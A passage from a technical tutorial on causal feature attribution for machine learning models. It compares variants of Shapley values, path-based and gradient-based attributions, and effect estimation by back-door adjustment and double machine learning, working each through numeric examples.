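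The opposite order is useful for checking for discrimination. Frye and colleagues simulated university admissions in which men were admitted more often than women. In one version, this happened only because more women applied to a competitive department. In the other, men also benefited from referrals that were not in the data. Revealing the department before gender gave gender an asymmetric value of nearly zero in the first version but not in the second. With real data, a non-zero value would be a reason to investigate but not proof of discrimination, because an unrecorded difference in qualifications could also produce it.

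Heskes and colleagues object that asymmetric values can change abruptly when an analyst adds an arrow that has no effect. Their example is XOR, a function that equals 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is 1, as when two coin tosses differ. Suppose the tosses do differ. The prediction is 1, the average prediction is 1/2, and each toss gets a Shapley value of 1/4. Now the analyst draws an arrow from the first toss to the second, although the tosses remain independent. Asymmetric values then allow only the order that puts the first toss first. Knowing the first toss alone doesn't change the probability that the tosses differ, so its asymmetric value is 0 and the second toss gets 1/2. The causal values stay at 1/4 each.

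*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) states that the symmetric and asymmetric versions coincide under the marginal rule. This is true for models that add up a separate term for each feature, such as f = 2x₂, but not for the coin tosses. Because the tosses are independent, the marginal and conditional rules give the same credit, which still depends on the order of the features.

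Frye and colleagues could reply that 0 and 1/2 correctly describe what each toss adds in that order. The objection still matters in practice, because an analyst who gets a causal arrow wrong may not notice. Frye and colleagues warn users to include only causal knowledge that a domain expert has verified.

### How the causal graph changes the credits

The same data can fit several causal graphs, and only some variants of the Shapley value distinguish between them. Bucur, in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, lists the patterns of credit for four graphs. With f = 2x₂, x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3, the credits for (X₁, X₂) are:

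| Shapley values | X₁ → X₂ | X₂ → X₁ | Hidden confounder | Each affects the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) |
| Conditional | (2, 4) | (2, 4) | (2, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Asymmetric conditional | (4, 2) | (0, 6) | (2, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Causal | (2, 4) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | (2, 4) |
| Asymmetric causal | (4, 2) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | (2, 4) |

Marginal and conditional values are the same for every graph, but causal values give X₁ credit only if setting X₁ would change X₂. Setting X₁ would not change X₂ if X₂ causes X₁, or if the two merely share a hidden cause. Conditional values give X₁ credit in these cases too, which is like crediting a barometer for the prediction of a model that uses only atmospheric pressure. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) calls this weakness "causal reversion".

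Frye and colleagues' asymmetric Shapley values avoid the mistake when X₂ causes X₁, because they then count only the order in which X₂ comes first. The mistake remains when a hidden confounder links the two features, because neither feature precedes the other and both orders count.

Few analysts can draw a complete causal graph, so Heskes and colleagues ask them only to sort the features into groups in causal order and to state, for each group, whether its features are related because of a hidden common cause or because they affect one another. For bike rentals, the order was the long-term trend, then season, then all the weather variables.

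The causal values equal the marginal ones if the analyst puts every feature in one group and attributes all associations to hidden common causes. If the analyst instead assumes that the features all affect one another, the causal values equal the conditional ones. An analyst who uses marginal or conditional values to represent effects among real features is therefore making one of these causal assumptions. Janzing and colleagues need neither assumption, since they only want to explain what the model's inputs do to its output.

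Jullum and colleagues' software computes causal and asymmetric Shapley values from information the user supplies. *Causal SHAP* (2025) instead learns the graph with the PC algorithm and estimates the strength of its arrows. This saves the user work, but PC's mistakes on real tables carry over into the explanation.

### Finding the causes of a prediction

So far, the explanation has used the same features as the model. But a bank's model may process thousands of individual transactions, while the bank explains its decisions in terms such as "irregular income". Changing one transaction might have almost no effect on the prediction, and "irregular income" can't be changed directly because it isn't an input to the model.

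Sani et al. address this problem for images, where a network receives pixels but people want explanations in terms of features such as wings or lungs. They take a table of understandable features, add the model's prediction as another column, and run FCI, a causal discovery algorithm that allows for hidden confounders. They constrain FCI so that the prediction cannot cause any feature. An arrow from a feature to the prediction then means that the feature causes the prediction, perhaps indirectly. A double-headed arrow means that they are associated only through a hidden common cause, and a circle at the feature's end means that either is possible given the data.

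To test this, Sani et al. generated pictures of bars, circles and triangles and built a classifier whose output depended only on vertical and horizontal bars. Triangles were more common in pictures with horizontal bars, so triangles also correlated with the output. Sani et al. then left horizontal bars out of the table, as an analyst might by mistake. FCI correctly listed vertical bars as a possible cause and connected triangles to the prediction by a double-headed arrow, a sign that something relevant was missing.

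Leaving out a feature can also make a Shapley value wrong. In another of their examples, the prediction includes the product of two features, Z₁ and Z₃, but the analyst has no data on Z₃. For a case with an average value of Z₁, the analyst calculates a Shapley value of zero for Z₁. The correct value is −½ times the product's coefficient times the covariance of Z₁ and Z₃, so it can be large.

With real networks, Sani et al. could only judge whether the results were plausible. For a pneumonia classifier, FCI most consistently picked fluid around the lung, partial lung collapse and infiltration, all relevant to the disease. But the analysis used only 240 X-rays, and the classifier was right for about 75% of the test images.

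Chen and Bhatia (2024), in *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models*, consider the simpler case where the table contains all the model's inputs. They warn against using a graph of the world to explain predictions, because a symptom can cause a model to predict a disease without causing the disease itself. In their *predictive graph*, arrows can only run from features to the prediction, and no hidden confounder affects both.

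A feature is then a direct cause of the prediction if changing it while holding all the others fixed can change the prediction. Chen and Bhatia prove that recorded data are enough to check this if every combination of feature values can occur. The analyst tests whether the prediction still depends on the feature among cases that match on all the others. With many features there are hardly any such cases, so Chen and Bhatia add assumptions similar to faithfulness. Under these assumptions, the direct causes are exactly the Markov boundary of the prediction, and existing algorithms can find it by comparing cases that match on fewer features. But the Markov boundary of the *outcome* may also contain the outcome's effects.

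If X₂ always equals X₁, no amount of recorded data can show which of them the model uses, but anyone who can run the model can find out by setting X₁ to 1 and X₂ to 0. Chen and Bhatia's method is therefore most useful to an outsider who has only a log of inputs and predictions. They tested it on randomly generated causal models with 100 variables, not on trained prediction models.

### Choosing values for a user's question

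Someone debugging a model and someone asking why a customer scored 74% may need different values:

| User's question | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Which inputs does the model use for this prediction? | Marginal values |
| What does each feature reveal about the prediction, given how features go together? | Conditional values |
| How much does a feature contribute, including through other features? | Causal values, with a causal order |
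| What does a feature add once its causes are known? | Asymmetric values, with a causal order |
| Which inputs cause the predictions in a log, if nobody can run the model? | Chen and Bhatia's method |
| Which understandable features cause the predictions, if the model uses raw data? | The method of Sani et al. |

Choosing Shapley values that better match the question does not necessarily lead to better decisions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight Shapley variants, including marginal and conditional ones, in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts. No variant made the reviewers more accurate than they were without an explanation, but explanations made them more confident. The study did not include causal values, which the researchers considered impractical for systems that must respond within milliseconds.

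These methods also don't show that a feature affects the outcome. Their value functions all average the model's prediction, f, so even do(X = x) in the causal rule only shows how the prediction would change if X were set to x. In the barometer model, for example, marginal, conditional, causal and asymmetric values all give a low reading a credit of 0.41, although the reading has no effect on storms.

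Heskes and colleagues blur this distinction when they write that each contribution aims to estimate a feature's total effect "on the target". That would be justified if the model were accurate, no hidden confounder affected both a feature and the outcome, and the outcome did not cause any feature. Setting the features would then change the average prediction and the average outcome by the same amount. In the renewal model, product need is a hidden confounder. Even with a correct graph of the eight features, a large discount could therefore get a negative causal value while making the customer slightly more likely to renew.

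## Separating direct, indirect and spurious influence

Discounts look harmful because their association with renewal combines the effect of a discount with differences between customers who get one and those who don't. If every relationship is linear, an analyst who knows the causal graph can separate the two using only arithmetic.

Let X be a student's weekly study time, M the number of practice exercises the student completes, Z a measure of motivation and Y the exam score, each counted from its average. U stands for everything else that affects study time:

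$$X = Z + U, \qquad M = 0.5X + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = 0.3X + 0.4M + 0.8Z + \text{noise}.$$

Z and U are independent, each with a variance of 1, and the noise terms are independent of everything else.

A student who studies one unit more than another scores 0.9 higher on average. Of this, 0.3 is the *direct* effect of study time. Another 0.2 is *indirect*, because one more unit of study leads to 0.5 more exercises, and each exercise adds 0.4 to the score. The remaining 0.4 is *spurious*. Half the variance in study time comes from motivation, so a student who studies one unit more is on average 0.5 units more motivated, and each unit of motivation adds 0.8 to the score.

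If a tutor made a student study one unit more, the expected score would rise by 0.5, the sum of the direct and indirect parts. A model with study time as its only feature would predict a rise of 0.9. A regression on all three features would give study time a coefficient of 0.3, which underestimates the benefit because the regression holds the number of exercises fixed.

### The causal explanation formula

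Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, extend this split to relationships of any shape. They start from the difference in average outcome between people with X = x₁ and people with X = x₀. Their *causal explanation formula* gets from one average to the other in three steps:

| Average | People | X acts directly as | Mediators are as they would be under |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Those with x₀ | x₀ | x₀ |
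| B | Those with x₁ | x₀ | x₀ |
| C | Those with x₁ | x₀ | x₁ |
| D | Those with x₁ | x₁ | x₁ |

B − A is the spurious part, since only the people change. C − B is the indirect part and D − C the direct part. The three add up to D − A, the observed difference. A and D are ordinary averages, but B and C describe situations that never occurred, such as keen students who study little. With confounders Z and mediators M, the analyst can estimate the parts as

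$$\text{spurious} = \sum_{z,m} E[Y \mid x_0,m,z]\,P(m \mid x_0,z)\,\bigl[P(z \mid x_1) - P(z \mid x_0)\bigr],$$

$$\text{indirect} = \sum_{z,m} E[Y \mid x_0,m,z]\,\bigl[P(m \mid x_1,z) - P(m \mid x_0,z)\bigr]\,P(z \mid x_1),$$

$$\text{direct} = \sum_{z,m} \bigl(E[Y \mid x_1,m,z] - E[Y \mid x_0,m,z]\bigr)\,P(m \mid x_1,z)\,P(z \mid x_1).$$

In each formula, only the term in square or round brackets compares the two values of X, and the other factors stay the same. The formulas require that the table include all the confounders of X and Y, and that no hidden variable affect both a mediator and X, Z or Y. The relevant combinations of values must also occur in the data. If a mediator is missing from the table, the influence that passes through it counts towards the direct part.

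For two students one unit of study apart, the formulas return 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. The statement of the shorter linear version mistakenly multiplies by the slope of X on Z, which is 1 here and would give a spurious part of 0.8. The proof correctly uses the slope of Z on X, which is 0.5.

When X and M interact, the order of the steps matters. The scheme above includes the interaction in the direct part. Zhang and Bareinboim also give a version that starts from the other group, which can produce different numbers.

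The formula was developed to investigate discrimination. In one example, a company hires people only for their education, in a society where educated people are less religious. Religious people get fewer jobs, and the formula correctly classifies the whole gap as spurious. In another simulation, two groups had almost the same hiring rate because the direct and indirect parts, each about 0.8, cancelled out.

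Y can be either the recorded outcome or a model's prediction. If it is the prediction, the direct part shows how the model uses the column for X. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) further divides the spurious part among the hidden influences behind the confounders. But both methods compare groups, and a user usually wants an explanation of one case.

### Credit for paths

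Suppose a student has motivation Z = 1, study time X = 2 and completed exercises M = 1.5, all measured from the average. One of the two units of study time comes from motivation and the other from U. Students who study this much complete 1 exercise more than average, so the remaining 0.5 is specific to this student. An accurate model, f = 0.3X + 0.4M + 0.8Z, predicts a score 2.0 above average. The marginal Shapley values are 0.8 for motivation, 0.6 for study time and 0.6 for exercises.

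*Shapley Flow* explains the prediction by giving credit to the arrows and paths of the causal graph instead of to features. In a linear model, the credit for a path is the value at its start times the coefficients along it:

| Path to the prediction | Credit |
|---|---|
| Motivation → prediction | 0.8 |
| Motivation → study time → prediction | 0.3 |
| Motivation → study time → exercises → prediction | 0.2 |
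| Other influences → study time → prediction | 0.3 |
| Other influences → study time → exercises → prediction | 0.2 |
| The student's own extra exercises → prediction | 0.2 |

The method needs a complete causal graph and a way to compute each feature from its causes. The credit flowing into a feature equals the credit flowing out, so every cut across the graph carries the same total of 2.0. The credit flowing out of each feature is 1.3 for motivation, 1.0 for study time and 0.6 for exercises. These values add up to 2.9 because some credit passes through several features and is counted more than once.

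*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* criticises Shapley Flow for this and for assuming that only features without incoming arrows can be sources of credit. Under that assumption, the unit of study that doesn't come from motivation would have no source. An analyst can answer the second criticism by drawing U and the student's own extra exercises as separate sources, as in the table above.

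### Intervening on arrows

The same paper proposes *DAG-SHAP*, which also explains the prediction but returns one number per feature. "DAG" stands for directed acyclic graph, a causal graph without loops. The method works as follows:

1. Draw the arrows between features, and an arrow from each feature to the prediction if the model uses it.
2. List the orders of arrows in which those entering a feature come before those leaving it.
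3. Switch on the arrows one at a time. An arrow that is on carries this student's value, while the others carry typical values given what is already on.
4. Average each arrow's change to the prediction over all the orders, and credit each feature with the arrows that leave it.

For the student, DAG-SHAP gives motivation 1.3, study time 0.5 and exercises 0.2. Each feature gets credit only for the part of its value that its causes don't explain. Asymmetric Shapley values are the same in this additive model, but the two methods can differ when features interact. The asymmetric method reveals a cause fully before its effects, so the cause gets no credit for interacting with them. DAG-SHAP can switch on the arrow from the cause to the prediction later, so the cause can get some of that credit.

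This reduces a problem with asymmetric values but doesn't remove it. In the coin-toss example, an unnecessary arrow changed the asymmetric values from 1/4 each to 0 and 1/2. With the same arrow, DAG-SHAP permits three orders, and averaging over them gives 1/6 and 1/3.

The DAG-SHAP paper also says that symmetric causal Shapley values credit a feature for its cause's influence. In the study example, they assign 1.02 to motivation, 0.62 to study time and 0.37 to exercises. Study time gets more than its own contribution of 0.5 because some orders set it to 2 before setting motivation, so it receives credit for both units.

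The paper supports this criticism with an example that has two features, X₁ and X₂. X₁ and a separate term e are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, X₂ equals X₁ + e, and the output is the larger of X₁ and X₂, which is always X₂. For a case with X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2, the paper calculates symmetric values of 0.75 and 1.25 for X₁ and X₂, and DAG-SHAP values of 1.5 and 0.5, and concludes that X₁ deserves the larger share. However, these calculations start from an output of 0, while the average output is 1. Starting from 1 gives symmetric values of 0.25 and 0.75, and DAG-SHAP values of 0.5 each. Equal shares make sense, since X₁ and e are each half a unit above average. The symmetric method still gives X₂ credit for part of X₁'s contribution, but the example does not show that X₁ deserves more than X₂.

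A defender of symmetric values could reply that the two methods serve different purposes. A tutor deciding whether to make a student study more doesn't care whether the student's present study time comes from motivation, because setting it has the same effect either way. DAG-SHAP better suits someone who wants to trace an unusual score to its source. Neither method's credit matches the effect the tutor needs to know, though. Raising study time from 0 to 2 would raise the expected score by 1.0, while the credits are 0.62 and 0.5.

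DAG-SHAP's test results depend on how one chooses the correct attribution. The paper makes a separate copy of each cause for every arrow leaving it, computes asymmetric causal values on this larger graph and adds up the copies. Average errors against this benchmark, for neural networks, were:

| Method | Simulated table | Census incomes | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
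| Marginal Shapley values | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
| Symmetric causal Shapley values | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

DAG-SHAP copies the causes so that each arrow in the causal graph can be credited separately. A low error shows that the software computes this credit as intended, but not that its way of dividing credit is better.

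The paper gives an example about heart-attack risk to defend using an attribution as the benchmark. Suppose a higher body mass index adds 5 percentage points on average and shorter sleep adds 4, but together they raise one person's predicted risk by 11. The average effects don't show how to divide the other 2 points between the two factors. This is a good reason to have attributions as well as effects, but it also means no experiment could prove a particular division correct.

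Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, object that such methods ignore which path was active in a given case. They describe a bank that checks credit scores only for men, approves those with good credit and rejects everyone else. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. If half of the applicants are men and half of each gender have good credit, the bank approves 25% of applicants. Marginal, symmetric causal and DAG-SHAP values would all subtract 12.5 percentage points for Alice's gender and 12.5 for her credit, although the bank never checked her credit score.

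Urbaniak and colleagues consider Alice, who was refused a loan but did not fail a credit check. They keep the fact that she did not fail a check fixed and ask what would have happened if she had been a man. She would have got the loan, so they identify gender as the cause. Their method averages over many choices of which facts to keep fixed, and it needs a causal model that can simulate these alternatives. It identifies what was responsible for the refusal but does not show how Alice could get a loan, since a man with her credit score would have failed the check.

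### Credit for the outcome

*Do-Shapley*, which Yonghan Jung and colleagues introduced in 2022, explains the outcome itself. It uses the ordinary Shapley formula with

$$v(S) = E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)],$$

while symmetric causal values have the prediction f in place of Y. For the student, both methods give 1.02, 0.62 and 0.37, because the model is accurate and contains the only confounder.

The effects on the prediction and on the real score differ if motivation is missing from the table. The best model is then 0.7X + 0.4M, and setting study time to 2 raises its prediction by 1.8 but the real expected score by only 1.0. Causal values for the prediction are still easy to compute. Do-Shapley correctly requires the 1.0, but nobody can calculate it from the remaining columns because motivation, now hidden, affects both study time and the score.

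Even without hidden confounders, the method requires the average outcome under intervention for every set of features, or 255 sets for eight features. The usual approach is to derive a formula for each set, called an *estimand*, that expresses the effect in terms of observable quantities. In 2025, Álvaro Parafita and colleagues proposed an *estimand-agnostic* approach, in which the analyst fits one causal model to the whole table and uses it to simulate all the interventions. This avoids the separate derivations, but the results still depend on the graph and the fitted equations, and simulation cannot recover an effect that the data do not determine.

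Do-Shapley gives no credit to a feature that doesn't affect the outcome. In the diabetes example, as Martin and Haufe point out, both carbohydrate intake and the glucose reading get zero. That is correct for someone who wants to prevent diabetes but no help to a doctor who wants to know what the blood test reveals. Martin and Haufe designed *cc-Shapley* ("causal context") for the doctor's question. It observes the feature of interest and intervenes on the others:

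$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = E[Y \mid X_j,\, do(S)] - E[Y \mid do(S)].$$

The value for $X_j$ is the Shapley-weighted average of these differences. Intervening on the glucose reading removes the arrows into it, so the reading no longer creates an association between breakfast and diabetes. For the patient with a light breakfast and a reading of 125, cc-Shapley assigns carbohydrate 0 points instead of 44 and still assigns the glucose reading 36. The two values no longer add up to the 80 points by which the patient's probability exceeds the average. Martin and Haufe accept this because treating the features alike caused carbohydrate to be credited for removing noise from the reading.

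To compute cc-Shapley, the analyst needs a causal graph without hidden confounders and fits an equation for each variable. The analyst then simulates an intervention that sets the context features, and compares two models trained on the simulated data, one with the feature $X_j$ and one without it. Eight features give 1,024 combinations of a feature and a context, and each requires this comparison.

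Martin and Haufe tested the idea on 3,000 random linear systems with eight features. When a second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it changed the first feature's coefficient considerably, but intervening on it did not. They also applied cc-Shapley to real protein measurements. The protein PKC had a slight positive association with the target by itself. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, but its cc-Shapley values kept the positive association. This is consistent with collider bias, but the researchers didn't compare either set of values with a known effect.

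Removing collider bias does not remove confounding. With no context, cc-Shapley uses the full slope of 0.9 for study time, including the spurious 0.4. If the noise in the number of exercises has a variance of 0.5, the student's cc-Shapley values are 1.02 for motivation, 1.02 for study time and 0.75 for exercises. Study time gets a much larger value than under do-Shapley because observing it still gives information about motivation. A large cc-Shapley value is therefore evidence that a feature is informative about the outcome, but not that changing the feature would help.

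### Weighting by estimated effects

An analyst without a graph can try *Causal SHAP*, which learns one. The PC algorithm looks for arrows, and a method called IDA uses regressions to estimate their strength, averaging over the directions that PC leaves open. Causal SHAP multiplies the strengths along each path from a feature to the outcome and adds up the paths to get a total effect $W_i$. It then computes causal Shapley values of the prediction, multiplies each by

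$$\gamma_i = \frac{|W_i|}{\sum_j |W_j|},$$

and rescales the results so that they add up to the prediction minus its average.

The paper reports lower scores for merely correlated features on simulated and real data. If the graph is right, the weights guarantee this, since a feature with no path to the outcome gets a weight of zero. But the weighted scores explain neither the prediction nor the outcome, because a feature the model relies on can get no credit, and the effects count twice, once in the causal Shapley values and again in the weights. In the study example, the total effects per unit are 1.3 for motivation, 0.5 for study time and 0.4 for exercises. Weighting changes the student's causal values from 1.02, 0.62 and 0.37 to 1.49, 0.35 and 0.17, which leaves study time with less than the 0.5 it adds independently of motivation.

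Rescaling can reverse the signs of the causal values. Suppose two features have causal values of +3 and −2, so the prediction is 1 above average, and their weights are 0.2 and 0.8. The weighted values are +0.6 and −1.6, which add up to −1. To restore the total of +1, the method multiplies both by −1, so the feature that raised the prediction ends up with −0.6 and the one that lowered it with +1.6. In the diabetes example, neither feature affects the outcome, so all total effects are zero and the formula for the weights divides by zero.

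### Following gradients through the graph

Shapley methods become slow when a table has hundreds of features. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adapts a faster method called integrated gradients. The original method moves in small steps from a baseline case to the case being explained. It multiplies the change in each feature at each step by the slope of the prediction with respect to that feature, then adds up the results.

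The causal version first fits a model that predicts each feature from its causes. It then splits every change in a feature into the part its causes explain, which it credits to them, and a remainder, which it credits to the feature. The credits still add up to the difference between the two predictions, so the method explains the prediction. The analyst has to supply a causal graph, and the prediction must change smoothly with the inputs, which is true of many neural networks but not of XGBoost.

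The basic version passes credit back along only one arrow. With the average student as the baseline, it gives motivation 1.1, study time 0.7 and exercises 0.2. Study time's 0.7 includes 0.2 that began with motivation and reached the prediction through study time and then exercises. An extended version passes credit back along two arrows, which moves that 0.2 to motivation and gives motivation 1.3, study time 0.5 and exercises 0.2.

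Michiels and colleagues compared the basic method with known effects in simulated systems of 100 to 1,000 features. For features without causes of their own, its ranking matched the true ranking almost perfectly. Causal Shapley values were nearly as accurate but took hours instead of minutes, while ordinary integrated gradients and conditional Shapley values did considerably worse. However, the known effects were on the *prediction*, and the researchers compared only rankings. They also gave both causal methods the simulation's true equations, which an analyst with real data would have to estimate.

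The methods give the example student these credits:

| Method | Explains | Motivation | Study time | Exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | Prediction | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Shapley Flow, by source | Prediction | 1.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| DAG-SHAP | Prediction | 1.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Causal integrated gradients, basic | Prediction | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Causal SHAP | A mixture | 1.49 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
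| Do-Shapley | Outcome | 1.02 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| cc-Shapley | Outcome | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.75 |
| *Effect of setting this feature alone* | *Outcome* | *1.30* | *1.00* | *0.60* |

No method matches the last row. The effects in that row overlap, because part of motivation's effect comes through study time, and they add up to 2.9. An attribution that must add up to 2.0 cannot report all of them in full.

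### When the graph is wrong

All the causal credits above depend on a correct graph. If the analyst gets an arrow wrong, the three parts of the study-time slope still add up to 0.9, but their sizes change:

| Graph | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Supposed effect of one more unit of study | Can the data reveal the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | – |
| Study time → motivation, instead of the reverse | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | No |
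| Exercises → study time, instead of the reverse | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Both of these arrows reversed | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | No |
| No arrow from motivation to score | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 | Yes |

In the second row, motivation becomes a mediator, so its 0.4 moves from the spurious part to the indirect part, and studying looks almost twice as useful as it is. This graph fits the data exactly as well as the correct one, and it isn't absurd, since students may become more motivated as they study.

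The third row mistakenly treats exercises as a confounder. Its graph implies that exercises and motivation are unrelated, but the data show that they are related. The last graph implies that motivation gives no further information about the score once study time and exercises are known, but a regression would show that it does. But if motivation weren't in the table, the analyst would get the same wrong split and have nothing to check it against.

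Credits for a single case can change even more. Reversing the arrow between motivation and study time lowers the student's DAG-SHAP value for motivation from 1.3 to 0 and raises the value for study time from 0.5 to 1.8, while the third value stays at 0.2. The data, the model and the prediction are the same, and marginal Shapley values would not change. An analyst who is unsure about an arrow can compute the credits both ways and report only what holds in both.

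Michiels and colleagues measured the damage on simulated gene data, where they knew which genes drove the process. They scored how well causal integrated gradients ranked these genes, with 0 for a random ranking and 100 for the best possible one. The correct graph gave 97.8. Corrupting the arrows among the driving genes gave:

| Change | 25% of arrows | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added false arrows | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
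| Removed true arrows | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| Reversed true arrows | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |

Extra arrows did little harm, presumably because the fitted model estimated their strength as about zero. The regression in the study example would do the same if the analyst added a needless arrow from motivation to exercises. With this method, including a doubtful arrow is therefore safer than leaving it out, as long as its direction is clear. The same advice doesn't apply to DAG-SHAP or asymmetric Shapley values, where a needless arrow restricts the permitted orders and can change the credits, as with the coin tosses.

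### Testing a method on known effects

Before relying on a method, an analyst can test it on simulated data that resemble the real problem:

1. Write a program that generates each variable from its causes. Include a confounder, a mediator, an effect of the outcome and a feature that does nothing.
2. Find the true effects by setting each feature to different values inside the program and averaging the outcomes, as Dillon and colleagues did for renewals.
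3. Delete the variables that the real table would lack, and train the prediction model on the rest.
4. Run the explanation method with the graph that would be available in practice, including likely mistakes.
5. Compare the signs, ranking and sizes of the results with the effects that the method is supposed to recover, and repeat with new random data.

In the study example, a method that estimates total effects should give 0.5 per unit of study, and one that estimates direct effects should give 0.3. A method that ranks study time correctly but gives 0.9 would pass a test of rankings and still mislead the tutor about the size of the effect.

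A good result on simulated data is weak evidence about real data if the simulation was designed to meet the method's assumptions. For some of their calculations on the 3,000 linear systems, Martin and Haufe learned the graph with LiNGAM, and the simulated systems met all of its assumptions. Real tables often don't meet these assumptions, and methods for learning graphs did much worse on real tables than on simulated ones.

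With real data, which method performs better can also depend on the measure used. Michiels and colleagues trained a network to recognise blood cells that had been exposed to interferon-β, a protein that activates the immune system. They compared causal integrated gradients with DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. The causal method gave higher ranks to genes thought to regulate the response, but DeepSHAP was better at finding genes whose activity had measurably changed. In one cell type, 98% of DeepSHAP's top 50 genes had changed, compared with 63% for the causal method. Michiels and colleagues suggest that regulators cause large changes in other genes without changing much themselves. That is plausible, but the list of regulators came from databases and another algorithm, and only an experiment that switches those genes on or off could confirm the explanation.

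## Estimating what changing a feature would do to the outcome

A manager can't use an attribution to learn how many more customers would renew if discounts were larger. Without an experiment, the analyst has to estimate this by comparing customers who received different discounts but were otherwise alike in the ways that matter.

### The back-door rule

For the barometer, averaging the storm rates at each pressure, weighted by how often each pressure occurs, gave the correct answer of 0.18. This calculation is called *back-door adjustment*. If C is the set of variables the analyst holds fixed, then

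$$E[Y \mid do(X=x)] = \sum_c E[Y \mid X=x, C=c]\,P(C=c).$$

A back-door path connects the feature to the outcome and begins with an arrow *into* the feature, as in discount ← product need → renewal. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, give the two conditions that the computer scientist Judea Pearl set for C:

1. C contains nothing that the feature affects, directly or indirectly.
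2. C blocks every back-door path between the feature and the outcome.

Holding a confounder fixed blocks the path through it, but holding a collider fixed opens a path that the collider had blocked. One variable can be a confounder on one path and a collider on another. In an example from Zhao and Hastie, X₄ affects both X₁ and Y, so the analyst must adjust for it. But X₄ is also a collider on the path X₁ ← X₃ → X₄ ← X₅ → Y, and adjusting for it opens that path, so the analyst must also adjust for X₃ or X₅.

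The data must also have overlap. If the sales staff never offered keen customers a large discount, the data contain no examples of how such customers respond to one.

### When a partial dependence plot shows an effect

A partial dependence plot averages the model's predictions with one feature set to the same value in every row. Zhao and Hastie point out that this calculation applies the back-door formula with all the other features as C. The curve therefore shows the feature's effect on the outcome if the model is accurate and the other features meet both conditions. In a storm model that uses pressure and the barometer reading, the curve for the reading is flat at 0.18, which is correct. If the reading is the only feature, the curve runs from 0.06 to 0.59.

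Zhao and Hastie tried this on house prices in 506 areas of Boston. They assumed that air pollution affected none of the other features and that those features blocked every back-door path. With three algorithms, prices hardly responded to nitrogen oxides until the concentration reached about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then they dropped. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is an effect of pollution or of remaining confounding.

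Distance from the city's employment centres breaks the first condition, because location can affect other features, such as the crime rate. Houses further out cost more on average, but the model's predicted price falls with distance when the other features stay fixed. Zhao and Hastie conclude that people pay more to live near the employment centres when areas are otherwise alike. The curve shows the direct effect of distance, so a reader who took it for the total effect would get the direction wrong.

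In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) ask what an analyst can conclude without a causal graph. They switch a yes-or-no feature from 0 to 1 in every row and average the change in the prediction. A non-zero average means that the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that no relevant variable is hidden, no feature is an effect of the outcome, the model is exact and the data are faithful to the unknown causal graph. Under these conditions, a feature that affects the outcome only through other features gets an average of zero, however useful it would be to change it.

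The theorem also includes the claim that every direct cause has a non-zero average effect, which is too strong. If a discount raised the chance of renewal by 10 points for half of the customers and lowered it by 10 points for the other half, the average effect would be zero. The faithfulness assumption allows this case if one half receives discounts more often than the other.

When a direct cause is hidden, Cheng and colleagues accept an observed effect of it as a substitute. That may be reasonable for judging whether a model is sensible, but it is too lenient for giving advice. Reported bugs would count as a correct finding because they reflect product need, even though reporting a bug has no effect on renewal. In simulations, the method found nearly all the direct causes when nothing was hidden, and about 70% when there were six hidden causes with no observed cause or effect of their own.

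### Double machine learning

Even with the right features, a prediction model can misjudge the effect of any one of them, because the fitting procedure rewards accurate predictions and not accurate effects. Double machine learning concentrates on a single feature. In its simplest version, the analyst assumes that

$$Y = \theta X + g(C) + \varepsilon, \qquad X = m(C) + \nu,$$

where the noise ε averages zero whatever X and C are, and ν averages zero whatever C is. The functions g and m can have any shape. The number θ is the effect on the outcome of raising X by one unit, and the analyst estimates it in three steps:

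1. Train a model to predict the feature from the confounders, and compute the residual $\tilde X = X - \hat m(C)$.
2. Train a model to predict the outcome from the confounders, without using the feature, and compute the residual $\tilde Y = Y - \hat\ell(C)$.
3. Regress the outcome residuals on the feature residuals:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i \tilde X_i \tilde Y_i}{\sum_i \tilde X_i^2}.$$

The predictions for each row should come from models trained on other rows. Otherwise a flexible model could memorise some of the noise that the last step needs.

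In the study-time example, motivation Z is the only confounder. The best prediction of study time from motivation is Z, and subtracting it from study time leaves U. The best prediction of the exam score from motivation is 1.3Z, and subtracting it from the score leaves 0.5U plus noise. Regressing what is left of the score on U gives a slope of 0.5, which is the total effect of one more unit of study.

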